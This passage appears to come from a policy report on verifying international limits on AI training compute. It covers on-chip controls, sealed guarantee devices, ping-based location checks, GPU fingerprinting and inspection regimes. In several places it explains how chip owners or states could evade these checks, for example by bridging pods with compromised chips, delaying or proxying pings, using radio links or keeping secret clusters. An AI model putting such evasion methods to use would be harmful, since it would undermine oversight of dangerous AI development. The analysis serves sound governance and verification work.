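Chips training a large model constantly exchange intermediate results over very fast connections. If the hardware allowed such connections only within small groups of chips, owners could run small jobs without much supervision, because a small enough group would take years to reach even the draft's cap.

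O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to set the limit. In a fixed pod, a chosen set of chips can exchange data with each other at full speed but with anything outside only slowly. One American proposal would keep each pod's outside traffic below 1 gigabyte a second. With an adjustable cap, each chip has a cryptographic ID and a maximum number of other chips it can connect to. Chips check each other's IDs before exchanging data, and only a trusted authority can authorize a change to the maximum. If the authority lowers it, the chips drop the extra connections.

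Either method could rely on encryption. Each chip would encrypt everything it sent, and the authority would control how many other chips received the keys to read it. The H100 has circuits to encrypt traffic to its host computer, but encrypting its faster connections to other chips would probably require separate circuits. Cluster management software can already report which chips are linked, and the draft American export rule of March 2026 would rely on software to prevent small purchases from being combined. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that such software can enforce a limit without leaving cheap ways around it.

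Link limits also have a weakness that licenses do not. An owner who wants to run a whole cluster without licenses has to break the control on every chip, but breaking only a few chips may be enough to build a bridge between separate pods. Each pod would train its own copy of the model, and the broken chips would pass averaged updates between the copies.

Better training methods may make even the bridge unnecessary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the sites synchronized only every 38 minutes. These models are small by frontier standards, and nobody knows how well the method will work for the largest ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues nevertheless think the long-term value of link limits is increasingly doubtful. Nobody has published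 an analysis of what speed limit would stop frontier training while sparing other scientific computing, either.

### A sealed device with rules that can change

Petrie and colleagues propose combining all four controls in a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which develops an idea from their co-author David Dalrymple. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through a "guarantee processor", which could read, sign and encrypt it. A sealed case would hold both processors. If someone tried to open it, sensors would trigger a circuit that wiped the device's private key, so the device could no longer sign anything. The circuit could also blow tiny fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

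"Flexible" refers to how much the device enforces. Owners could use it only to prove claims about their work, or they could also bind their own chips to a rule for a fixed period, with no way to revoke it early. Two governments could take turns doing this with parts of their stocks. In a stricter arrangement, every device would obey rules approved by a group of states and would stop working unless it installed an update every few months. A fallback set of rules could always allow small clusters and approved models, so an owner who lost a license would keep some use of the chips. Flaws in the fallback would be hard to repair, though, because nobody could force owners to update it.

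Dalrymple originally imagined a device that checked every rule by itself and reported nothing. He and his co-authors now think that early versions cannot work this way. A chip cannot detect its user's intentions. A search for flaws in a computer system, for example, looks the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. Relying on the device alone would also require it to be almost perfect, and nobody could justify that much trust in a technology before it had been widely used.

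Rivals must also trust whoever built the device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that experts from both sides review an open design or create one together. If they cannot cooperate that closely, each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless their outputs matched. As an illustration, the paper suggests that using two processors might raise overhead from 5 percent to 10 percent.

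They would also have inspectors watch production and take a random sample, perhaps one device in a thousand, for thorough testing. If a manufacturer slipped 1,000 compromised devices into the supply, the chance that the sample included at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

A thousand H100s could complete a run at the 10²⁴ cap in twelve days, so a 37 percent chance of missing all of them is high for that agreement. A cheat aiming for 10²⁷ FLOP would need far more devices, and the sample would almost certainly include some of them. Aarne and Petrie would also send devices to customers at random, so that a cheat could not easily collect the compromised ones.

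Petrie and colleagues argue that states would have good reason to keep such an agreement. In their model, it holds if a state that broke it would have at most a 75 percent chance of winning the ensuing race, if uncontrolled development carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and if winning is worth no more than about one and a half times as much as the existing balance of power. A simplified calculation shows that, at these limits, breaking the agreement is worth almost the same as keeping it. If keeping it is worth 1, winning 1.5, and losing or catastrophe 0, then breaking it is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01. Faster detection would lower the violator's chance of winning and make the agreement safer. But a government that valued winning at three times the existing balance of power would find cheating attractive even with a 40 percent chance of success.

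Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the device is feasible, but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the published designs do not address how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through a second processor.

### What exists and what needs new hardware

The table below combines the details O'Gara and colleagues gave in May 2025 with the ratings in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* from April 2026. In those ratings, "near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no basic research, and "speculative" means nobody has a clear way to build it.

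| Control | In shipped chips | Possible with firmware or software | Needs new or added hardware | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Yes, on the H100 | Reports on firmware version and license use | Protection from an owner with a laboratory | Near-term for commercial use; needs R&D against states |
| Operating license | Only the security features it relies on | Petrie's offline license | Security blocks or a sealed processor | Needs R&D if built into hardware |
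| Metering | Yes, but owners can reach the counters | Licenses that read those counters | Tamper-resistant counts and receipts | Needs R&D |
| Link limits | No | Reports from management software | Encryption on the links between chips | Speculative on the chip; near-term in outside network equipment |

Firmware can therefore provide some version of three of the four controls, but each lacks protection against the chip's owner.

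### How long development and deployment would take

Estimates of the time required depend on the attacker. CNAS distinguishes an owner who spends little on attacks and fears discovery, one who spends heavily but wants to stay hidden, and one who does not mind getting caught. A government that cheats on a treaty while claiming to honor it is the second type.

Weak controls could arrive within months. Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a first version of his firmware license in three months and a more robust one in six, and that it could reach chips within a year. He called the development estimate rough because chip makers do not publish design details. The estimate also leaves out the time needed to persuade or compel anyone to install the firmware.

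Stronger controls would take years. CNAS thinks leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of serious work. Scher and colleagues give a range of two to five years, based on Aarne's research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds about four years for enough chips to carry the controls, a figure also taken from the CNAS study. On CNAS's figures, a program started at the end of 2026 would reach wide deployment between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

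Even the fastest schedule would delay a compute limit by five and a half years. At the yearly rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, the computation needed for a given capability would fall more than 400-fold in that time. More firms may also be making advanced chips by then, which would make it harder to require the controls in every new chip.

MIRI's estimate of one to two years for retrofitting looks much more hopeful, because adding controls to existing chips avoids the years-long wait for new chips to replace them. But the estimate leaves out the time engineers need to develop the controls. Adding CNAS's estimate for development brings the total to two and a half to six years. MIRI's estimate also assumes that the verifier has already located the chips, so supporters of leaving chips in place can use it only if they have a nearly complete register.

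Technicians would have to fit almost 28,000 sealed cases a day to cover the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count within two years. The cases could obstruct the powerful cooling that AI chips need, and would keep technicians from making ordinary repairs. In a cluster of thousands of chips, even rare false alarms from the tamper sensors could interrupt training.

Cheaper retrofits are possible. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider adding hardware to existing chips, as well as changing firmware and software. One option is for the network card to do the job of the guarantee processor. A single secured card could monitor the network traffic of a whole server, so the daily number of retrofits would fall to about 3,500 for servers with eight chips. Locks, seals and cameras would provide the physical protection at first.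 The card would not monitor traffic between chips inside the server, but it could still help reveal whether the server had joined a larger run.

### What would govern the existing stock

Until the new controls are widespread, most chips will have only the security features they shipped with. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the number of these chips grows with every year of delay, and they favor methods that work on existing chips over those that require a redesign.

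Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census based on chip makers' sales records and any government registers. They expect it to find most of the chips, because fairly few multinational companies own them and these companies already keep records for export control. Inspectors would then make random visits to check that nobody had assembled unregistered chips into a large cluster. States could limit the size of clusters built from chips that lack the new controls, and recall some of those chips for retrofitting. Consumer graphics cards could probably remain exempt, since a state or large company would find it hard to collect enough of them unnoticed. Aarne and Petrie admit that governments could press companies to falsify their records, and that nobody could rule out a secret data center.

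Firmware licenses could cover part of the stock sooner. Petrie suggests that the US government require owners to install them, or make installation a condition for easier approval of future chip purchases. The manufacturer could also make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives would work on a company that expects to keep buying American chips. A state that planned to cheat could decline the update, and other governments would see only that its chips did not report. They could treat the missing reports as a violation if the agreement made reporting compulsory, but they would need inspectors to find out what the chips were doing.

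CNAS would introduce the controls in stages, starting with firmware licenses on chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling. Later chips would show inspectors evidence of tampering, and chips after those would resist tampering well enough to make inspections less necessary. This order is sensible for export control, but a treaty would need the most inspectors at the beginning, when the chips' built-in protections are weakest.

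The cap largely determines whether random visits would be enough in those years. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors would have years to notice that a registered cluster of 10,000 H100s was breaking the rule. A cluster a tenth of that size could exceed MIRI's limit between visits. A low cap would therefore require nearly continuous monitoring of existing chips, even if their owners never had to move them.

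## Checking a chip's location from a distance

A verifier that relies on random visits has to know whether registered chips stay put between visits. It can check this remotely, usually with a ping, a timed exchange of messages between a known server and the chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains the method in detail. It deals mainly with smuggling, where the question is usually which country a chip is in. A treaty would need more precision, because an owner could move chips from a registered building to a secret one in the same country.

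### From a timed reply to a distance

GPS works badly for locating AI chips. Satellite signals often fail to penetrate data center walls, and IAPS cites a demonstration in which researchers faked GPS signals for about $200. A ping needs only a network connection and a private signing key, which chips such as the H100 already have.

Suppose an owner has registered a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from the verifier's server in Singapore. The check would work as follows:

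1. The server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, and starts its clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, say after 5 milliseconds. It checks the signature against the chip's public key. Because the number was new, the owner cannot have recorded the reply in advance.
4. The server halves the time and multiplies it by the speed of light in fiber, which is about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. The result is 500 km, so the chip cannot be in mainland China.
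5. Servers in other places repeat the test, and the verifier compares the results.

The calculation in step 4 is

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond.

If a round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 5 ms × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km away, and each additional millisecond adds 100 km to that limit. The chip may be much closer, because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest path. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York passed through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, traveling 11,050 km between cities about 7,500 km apart. Delays in network equipment and the time spent computing the signature also make the chip look farther away than it is. The verifier can repeat the ping and use the fastest reply, which gives the tightest limit.

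### Owners can add delay but cannot remove it

An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer. If the chip in Kuala Lumpur could answer in 3 milliseconds but waited another 7, the reply would show only that the chip was within 1,000 km of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a reply from there through fiber takes at least 38 milliseconds, and no software can shorten that time.

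A fast reply is thus good evidence that the chip is near the server, while a slow one is weak evidence that it is far away. The verifier can therefore make the owner responsible for producing fast replies. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that an owner who slows the replies will enlarge the area where the chip could be, perhaps to the whole globe, which would itself make regulators suspicious.

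The physical limit is looser than the formula suggests, because radio signals travel at nearly 300,000 km a second, about 50 percent faster than light in fiber. Someone with a radio link could answer a server 1,500 km away in 10 milliseconds and appear to be within 1,000 km. The verifier could base its calculation on the higher speed, which no signal can beat, but every bound would be 50 percent wider. Many honest owners would then fail to show that their chips were close enough. After experiments with real ping times, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases.

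The verifier could instead estimate distances from each route's usual delays. This narrows the chip's location to a smaller area but is easier to cheat. If ordinary traffic between two cities covered only 100 km per millisecond, the verifier would take a 10-millisecond round trip to mean that the chip was 500 km away. A chip 1,000 km away could respond just as quickly over a direct private cable. IAPS warns that a well-equipped owner could use such cables to beat the expected speeds.

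Using several servers narrows the area where the chip could be. If two servers are 1,000 km apart and measurements show that the chip is within 600 km of one and 500 km of the other, it must be where the two circles overlap, in a lens-shaped area 100 km wide and about 450 km long. A third server off to one side can cut off much of that length. But the circles are small only if some of the servers are close to the chip. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, which makes a difference of one millisecond in the round trip, so it would be hard to tell from a server in Berlin which of the two places a chip was in.

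This is a problem for a treaty, though export controls can often avoid it. To locate a rival's chips precisely, the verifier needs servers on the rival's territory. If the host state secretly moved one of these servers close to a hidden cluster, chips there would seem to be near the server's official address. Someone would have to guard the servers, or regularly confirm their positions by pinging them from servers abroad.

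### Tests on real machines

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have successfully demonstrated the ping method on Nvidia's H100, but it gives no measure of accuracy. The demonstration used known servers rented from Google's cloud service, so a verifier might not need to build its own network.

In June, Alpay and Alpay (2026) published detailed results in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They wanted to let customers who rent a GPU check that it is in the promised data center, without help from the provider or Nvidia. For their best result, they used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices around the world, to time connections to the computer that housed a rented Nvidia B200. Of the 169 devices that got an answer, one reported a physically impossible time for its registered position,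 so they discarded it. The other 168 placed the computer within 44 km of its claimed site. The closest device measured a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which means the computer was at most 79 km from that device. The measurements also ruled out all 11 decoys, places where the computer might have been if the provider had lied.

They had less success where there were fewer devices nearby:

| Machine tested | Devices that got an answer | Tightest single bound | Estimated position | Decoys ruled out |
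|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 169, one discarded | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| GPU server said to be in Sofia | 30 of 48 | 3,168 km | Continent only | 9 of 11 |

In the Sofia test, the timings could not rule out Reykjavik, almost a continent away. They did rule out decoys including Sydney, Tokyo and New York, but a method can reject such distant cities without being able to tell neighboring countries apart. Even the B200 result would not let a treaty verifier detect every move, since an owner could take the machine across a metropolitan area and still meet the 79 km bound.

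Unlike the ping method, the B200 test timed an answer that came from a network port on the host computer and carried no signature from the chip. The test therefore located only the computer, and a dishonest provider could have left an ordinary server at the claimed site to answer while the GPU worked elsewhere. Nobody in the study was trying to deceive the testers, and Alpay and Alpay recommend this kind of test for cooperative hosts.

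The discarded reading shows the risk of relying on public devices whose locations other people have registered. *GeoFINDR* (2025), a system for checking where cloud machines are, used the better-documented part of the same network, about 850 fixed devices with verified locations. It still recommends dedicated servers for real use.

### Recognizing a chip by its imperfections

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Wayne Tee and Jonathan Happel propose identifying a chip by small manufacturing differences, which would guard against an owner who has extracted the chip's key. The server sends a number called a seed, which the chip uses to run a short program. The program makes the chip's many processing units race to update a shared counter. The order in which they succeed varies slightly from chip to chip and also depends on the seed. The verifier compares this order, the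 chip's fingerprint, with results recorded before the chip was sold. Using a new seed each time keeps the owner from replaying an old answer.

The test covered 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud marketplace. Each ran the program ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. Tee and Happel used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to match the remaining two. They identified the right chip from a single run 98.8 percent of the time. When they took the better match from a pair of runs, they identified every chip correctly, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 98.5 to 100 percent. In a smaller test on eight GPUs, 16 different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

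A verifier would have to tell apart far more than twenty-four chips. Tee and Happel expect to need more runs per chip as the number of chips grows. They have not yet shown that a fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages, changes temperature or moves to another building. Nobody recorded the fingerprints of chips already in use before they were sold, so someone would have to supervise the first recording. Otherwise, an owner could register one chip as another.

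A single run of the fingerprinting program takes about 2.9 seconds, which is very long for a location check. In that time, light in fiber could travel to a place 290,000 km away and back. The verifier would have to subtract the program's normal running time and treat only the rest as travel time. If the owner made the program 1 percent faster, perhaps by raising the chip's clock speed, the 29 milliseconds saved could hide a move of up to 2,900 km. Fingerprinting could therefore help confirm a chip's identity well before it could replace a signed, timed reply.

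Alpay and Alpay also fingerprinted GPUs by measuring how long each part of a GPU took to reach different areas of memory. The pattern barely changed on a consumer RTX 5090 that ran at full load for six hours. Their method distinguished it from a second GPU of a different model, which is easier than telling apart 24 copies of the same chip. They argue that fingerprints would stop a provider from passing timing tests on to a decoy. But their system times the network connection and reads the fingerprint in separate steps, so a provider could still answer the timing test at one place and send the fingerprint test to another.

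### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a location tool in use. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported in December 2025 that the company had privately demonstrated the tool, an optional software update that would estimate from network delays which country a chip was in. Nvidia released it as part of Fleet Intelligence, a service that helps data center operators track their GPUs.

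A small program on each host computer sends measurements to Nvidia's cloud service, Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia's introduction to the service, it keeps an inventory of the GPUs, monitors their health, raises alerts and uses attestation to check their integrity. Nvidia's installation guide limits attestation to Blackwell chips, such as the B200, and later generations. The service can monitor the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but it can't attest them, so it provides no signed evidence for many of the chips that a treaty would have to cover first.

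On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that the service covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs, about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Nvidia's figure is self-reported and not broken down by chip generation. Most customers could choose whether to install the tool, but Nvidia will now require it for neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI computing, based outside the United States. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool is meant to verify the chips' identity and location for audits by the US Commerce Department.

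Knowing the country is useful for such an audit, because it can show that chips bought by a company in Malaysia are responding from China. Under a compute limit, however, the United States and China would both have large stocks of chips, and a violator would not need to take any abroad. Inspectors could not use a country-level result to tell a declared site from a secret one. Installing the program also requires administrator rights on the host computer, and an owner with those rights can remove it.

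### What a ping leaves unknown

A chip cannot respond to pings without power, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that pings provide little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Smugglers often divert chips at this stage, before anyone has switched them on and established their usual location. The first sign of diversion may be that an expected chip never starts responding.

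Chips also sometimes fail to reply when no one has broken the rules. They break down, technicians remove them for repair, networks fail, and some laboratories keep their computers off the internet for security. Changes in internet routing can make a chip seem to have moved when it has not. A verifier can record missed replies and look for patterns, but it cannot treat every one as a violation.

Chips that stop responding to location checks are more worrying under a low compute cap. An owner can disconnect a cluster from the outside network and still train a model, because the chips need only the training data and their links to one another. If the verifier allowed two weeks to repair a failed connection, a thousand H100s could reach the MIRI draft's cap, which would take them twelve days, before an inspector arrived. The verifier could shorten the period, but would then have to send inspectors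 to many more honest owners.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another method, in which systems that belong together regularly check that the others are still present. This could expose someone taking a few chips from a declared site, even if the distance was too short for a ping to measure. The checks do not establish where the systems are, so they would not detect an owner moving the whole group.

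Even a perfect location check doesn't show what the chip is doing. Joseph Hoefer makes this objection in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025). A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers in the region, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a common version of the problem, in which Chinese firms rent computing power from data centers abroad. Those chips would pass a location check because they are where they should be.

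A registered chip can take part in a forbidden training run without moving, so to check a compute limit, the verifier would have to combine pings with metering or inspections. The limited information in a ping also makes it easier for owners to accept, since, as AI Frontiers reports, a timed reply does not give access to the data that the chip processes.

### The dispute over feasibility

The American debate is about the Chip Security Act, a bill still before Congress in early December 2026 that would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in its March 2026 *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*, saying it would mandate "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips. The association also warned that rushing such features into law could reduce trust in American chips.

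Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a co-sponsor of the House bill, says Nvidia was more confident in private. According to the Argentine news outlet Infobae, he told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could do it, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account. Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is practical, so his recollection alone is weak evidence.

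Nvidia's public statements and products strongly suggest that a country-level check on a cooperative customer is feasible and not wholly new. AI Frontiers reported in May 2025 that the company had called a system for sending limited data, including location, technically feasible to develop. Nvidia has since built one and is requiring some customers to use it. Reuters reported in 2025 that Google also tracks the location of chips in its data centers, according to two people with direct knowledge of its operations. But Google has no reason to deceive its own tracking system, so its experience is weak evidence of how well the method resists cheating.

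Industry groups have a stronger case when they say nobody has tested these systems at scale. In a joint letter, CCIA and other trade associations asked lawmakers to have government and industry engineers evaluate the technology before making it compulsory. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that this demand is circular if the industry also opposes the deployment that would provide the test. Fleet Intelligence could provide that test, since it covers enough GPUs to show how often correctly located chips stop reporting or appear to be in the wrong place. Nvidia would have to publish the results or let independent researchers examine them.

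Hoefer argues that owners could easily disable pings or route them through proxy computers. He is right that they could disable them, but a proxy that only forwards messages would be little help to a smuggler because it would lengthen the round trip. To make a distant chip look close, the proxy would have to sign the reply itself, which would require the chip's key.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software system against smuggling would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a larger IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 servers that would each cost about $25,000 a year. Even the upper figure is about 4 percent of the price of one cluster of 10,000 H100s, at the $31,000 a chip implied by the MIRI draft. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that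 federal spending under the bill would total about $12 million through 2031.

The bill would also accept site inspections or sworn statements from companies as evidence of location. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research group, found in September 2026 that pings were the cheapest option. MIT Technology Review also considers them the hardest to evade. IAPS would use pings first, then send inspectors or ask for a live video tour if a result looked wrong.

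Location checks may be less feasible if the chips' owner is a government. IAPS says treaty verification may require provably secure hardware or software, and it expects technically advanced opponents to be able to manipulate ping systems. None of the published tests involved an owner trying to cheat.

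## Combining inspected large clusters with tracked small ones

Inspectors can guard a large data center well, but they cannot monitor every server room in the world. For a university laboratory with a dozen chips, a location check may be good enough, even if a government could defeat it. Several researchers therefore want an agreement to use both methods. In one design, inspectors monitor the large clusters and a registry lists the small ones. Another adds on-chip controls to the cameras and inspectors in the inspected buildings. In a third, states gather their chips now, and owners take them back once engineers have shown that the controls work.

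### Inspecting the large clusters and registering the rest

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI development, points out that relatively few large data centers hold most of the world's AI computing power. The rest of the chips are spread across many small holdings, where a permanent team of inspectors would cost far more per chip.

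MIRI's draft agreement already separates the two groups, placing clusters above 16 H100-equivalents under inspection and leaving smaller holdings with their owners. For the smaller holdings, states would only have to make a reasonable effort to monitor chip sales and to notice anyone assembling a new cluster. MIRI does not ask owners to register every chip, because it expects few loose chips to be missing from the records once inspectors have cataloged the clusters.

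*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), also published by MIRI, recommends a registry to which owners would report whenever they acquired, transferred or scrapped a chip. The chips would also respond to location checks. The verifier could add the random visits that Aarne and Petrie propose.

Remote checks would save much travel. If 5 percent of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count are in groups of 16, they occupy about 63,000 sites, and visiting each one once a year would take more than 170 visits a day. With a registry and location checks, inspectors could concentrate on owners whose chips had stopped responding or whose records were inconsistent.

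Weaker controls can be enough for small holdings because an owner with 16 chips cannot do much alone. This reasoning holds only if small owners do not work together.

### On-chip controls as one layer among several

The treaty text for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies lists on-chip controls, including retrofitted ones, among six ways to check what chips are doing at a declared site. Inspectors would use them alongside methods such as cameras and power measurements. The verifier may also restrict the chips' computing speed or numerical precision to separate permitted work from forbidden training.

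A chip at an inspected site needs less protection than one in its owner's private laboratory, where the owner can spend months taking it apart. Cameras at the site would show anyone removing the chip, so it mainly has to resist attacks through software. Inspectors can also compare the chip's reports with readings from their own instruments. If the meters in a cluster showed that it was mostly idle while the building drew nearly full power, the operator would have to explain the difference.

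Some limits can work here without trust in the chip. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips that exchange data with each other at full speed but have only a slow connection to everything else. That connection could carry text to and from users but not the updates that chips exchange in training. Inspectors would need physical access to the cables but would not have to see the owner's code. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology.

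*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes a longer list of safeguards. In Rahman's summary, it combines a chip registry with on-chip controls, and its six layers of verification include whistleblower programs and ordinary intelligence work. Rahman calls the layers independent, which affects how often all of them would miss the same violation. If each layer misses half of all violations, independently of the others, all six will miss the same one one time in 64. But if three of them depend on access that the host state can withdraw, those three fail together, and the chance of missing a violation rises to one in 16.

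*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also argues for combining imperfect tools. Its co-authors include Aarne, who has designed on-chip controls, and Scher, who argues for consolidation, though not every co-author endorses every claim. The paper deliberately makes four pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too.

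Even so, they think states could verify compliance with rules on data center computing after five years of serious effort, though not today. In one of their schemes, states would install single-purpose verification hardware in data centers and build a shared data center that both sides had checked. Computers there could analyze confidential records without revealing them to the other side. This design still needs new hardware, but verification would not depend entirely on hardware in a building that only its owner controls.

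### Gathering chips now and releasing them later

MIRI prefers to gather chips while on-chip controls are weak and to stop requiring this once the controls are strong. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the sealed device in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues expect strong controls to take longer, between two and five years.

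With the chips already in a few places, technicians could fit the devices in bulk while inspectors from both sides watched. That would be much safer than mailing devices to owners and trusting them with the installation. Owners might accept the move more readily if they expected to get their chips back.

However, someone has to decide when the controls are good enough. A government that benefits from keeping its rival's chips under guard has a reason to keep asking for more tests. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China vetoes that each could use to block the release of the other's chips. States could reduce this risk by agreeing on the test beforehand. For example, they could release chips of a given type if expert teams from both countries, working in a well-equipped laboratory, failed to break the controls in six months. Even a good test would leave some doubt, because the teams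 could miss a flaw that someone else finds later.

### Why MIRI drew the line at sixteen chips

An agreement that treats small holdings differently needs to say what counts as small. MIRI's line of 16 H100s comes from the time that many chips would need to reach the draft's two limits on training. It assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which runs at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on an H100, and chips that achieve half of their maximum speed. Together, 16 of them then perform

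16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

At that speed, they take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft begins to require monitoring, and about two years to reach its cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. These assumptions favor the person training the model but are realistic. The faster arithmetic and the lost time cancel out, so the result is the same as for chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s without interruption.

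MIRI thinks few people would spend two years on a run of that size. It accepts the risk of smaller runs that owners could finish sooner, provided that the agreement also restricts research on better training methods. The threshold exempts hobbyists, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and nobody accumulates that much computing power by keeping old game consoles. MIRI also chose the threshold partly because smaller clusters are harder to find, and it expects that finding even clusters of 16 H100s will be a challenge.

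Some readers of the proposal thought the limit was stricter than necessary. One calculated that 16 H100s, using 16-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would need almost 2,000 years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used in the largest training runs. Since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader suggested allowing 64 chips, which would still need about 50 years to match a frontier model even if algorithms became ten times as efficient.

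MIRI replied that its cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, 500 times lower, which a cluster of 64 chips could reach in six months. So the disagreement about the number of chips is mostly about the cap. A government that accepted a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP could let owners keep far larger clusters and would have far fewer clusters to find.

The line could also be too high. MIRI says the inspectorate might have to lower it, perhaps to 8 H100s. The main reason is that training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. To keep the same two-year margin after one year of such progress, the verifier would have to lower the line to about 5 chips on the slow estimate, or to about a quarter of a chip on the fast one, which no inspectorate could enforce. If restrictions on research held progress to 50 percent a year, the rate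 Rahman assumes under an agreement like MIRI's, the line would have to fall to 8 chips after about 20 months.

Barnett also worries about small clusters because a few GPUs are enough to run a leading model, even though training it may take 10,000 or even 100,000. He puts the parameters of the largest open models at around one terabyte, which would fit in the 1.28 terabytes of memory on 16 H100s. If someone trained a dangerous model and it leaked, owners of clusters small enough to be exempt could run it. Barnett concludes that the verifier would then have to monitor even small clusters, which might be too difficult. The exemption for small owners is therefore safe only if nobody has trained such a model yet.

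### Training spread over many small sites

Sixteen H100s can perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. If owners could pool their chips without loss, two such sites would reach MIRI's cap in a year, about 20 would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 200 would reach 10²⁶. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 2,000 sites with a total of 32,000 chips.

In practice there are losses, because chips that train one model have to keep their copies of it in agreement. In ordinary training they exchange updates after every step. Low-communication methods let each site train its own copy for many steps before the sites send one another a compressed summary of what changed, combine the summaries and continue from the same model. They exchange much less data this way, but the copies diverge between exchanges, so each operation improves the model somewhat less.

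*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes the largest published experiment over ordinary internet connections, in which volunteers trained a model with 72 billion parameters for rewards on a blockchain network. Up to 20 sites contributed to each round, 17 on average, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. Their connections received up to 500 megabits a second and sent up to 110.

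A month later, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, reported a method from Google that lets the other groups of chips continue if one group fails or falls behind. The table compares these results with INTELLECT-1, the earlier run that synchronized every 38 minutes.

| Run | Largest model | Separate groups of chips | Connection | Loss |
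|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion parameters | Up to 14, with 8 H100s each | Ordinary internet | 18 percent of the time spent on communication |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20, with at least 8 B200s each | 500 megabits a second in, 110 out | 5.5 percent of the time |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 9 billion | 8 | About a hundredth of the usual bandwidth | No clear loss of quality |

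Google DeepMind (2026) also used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a model with 12 billion parameters in four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

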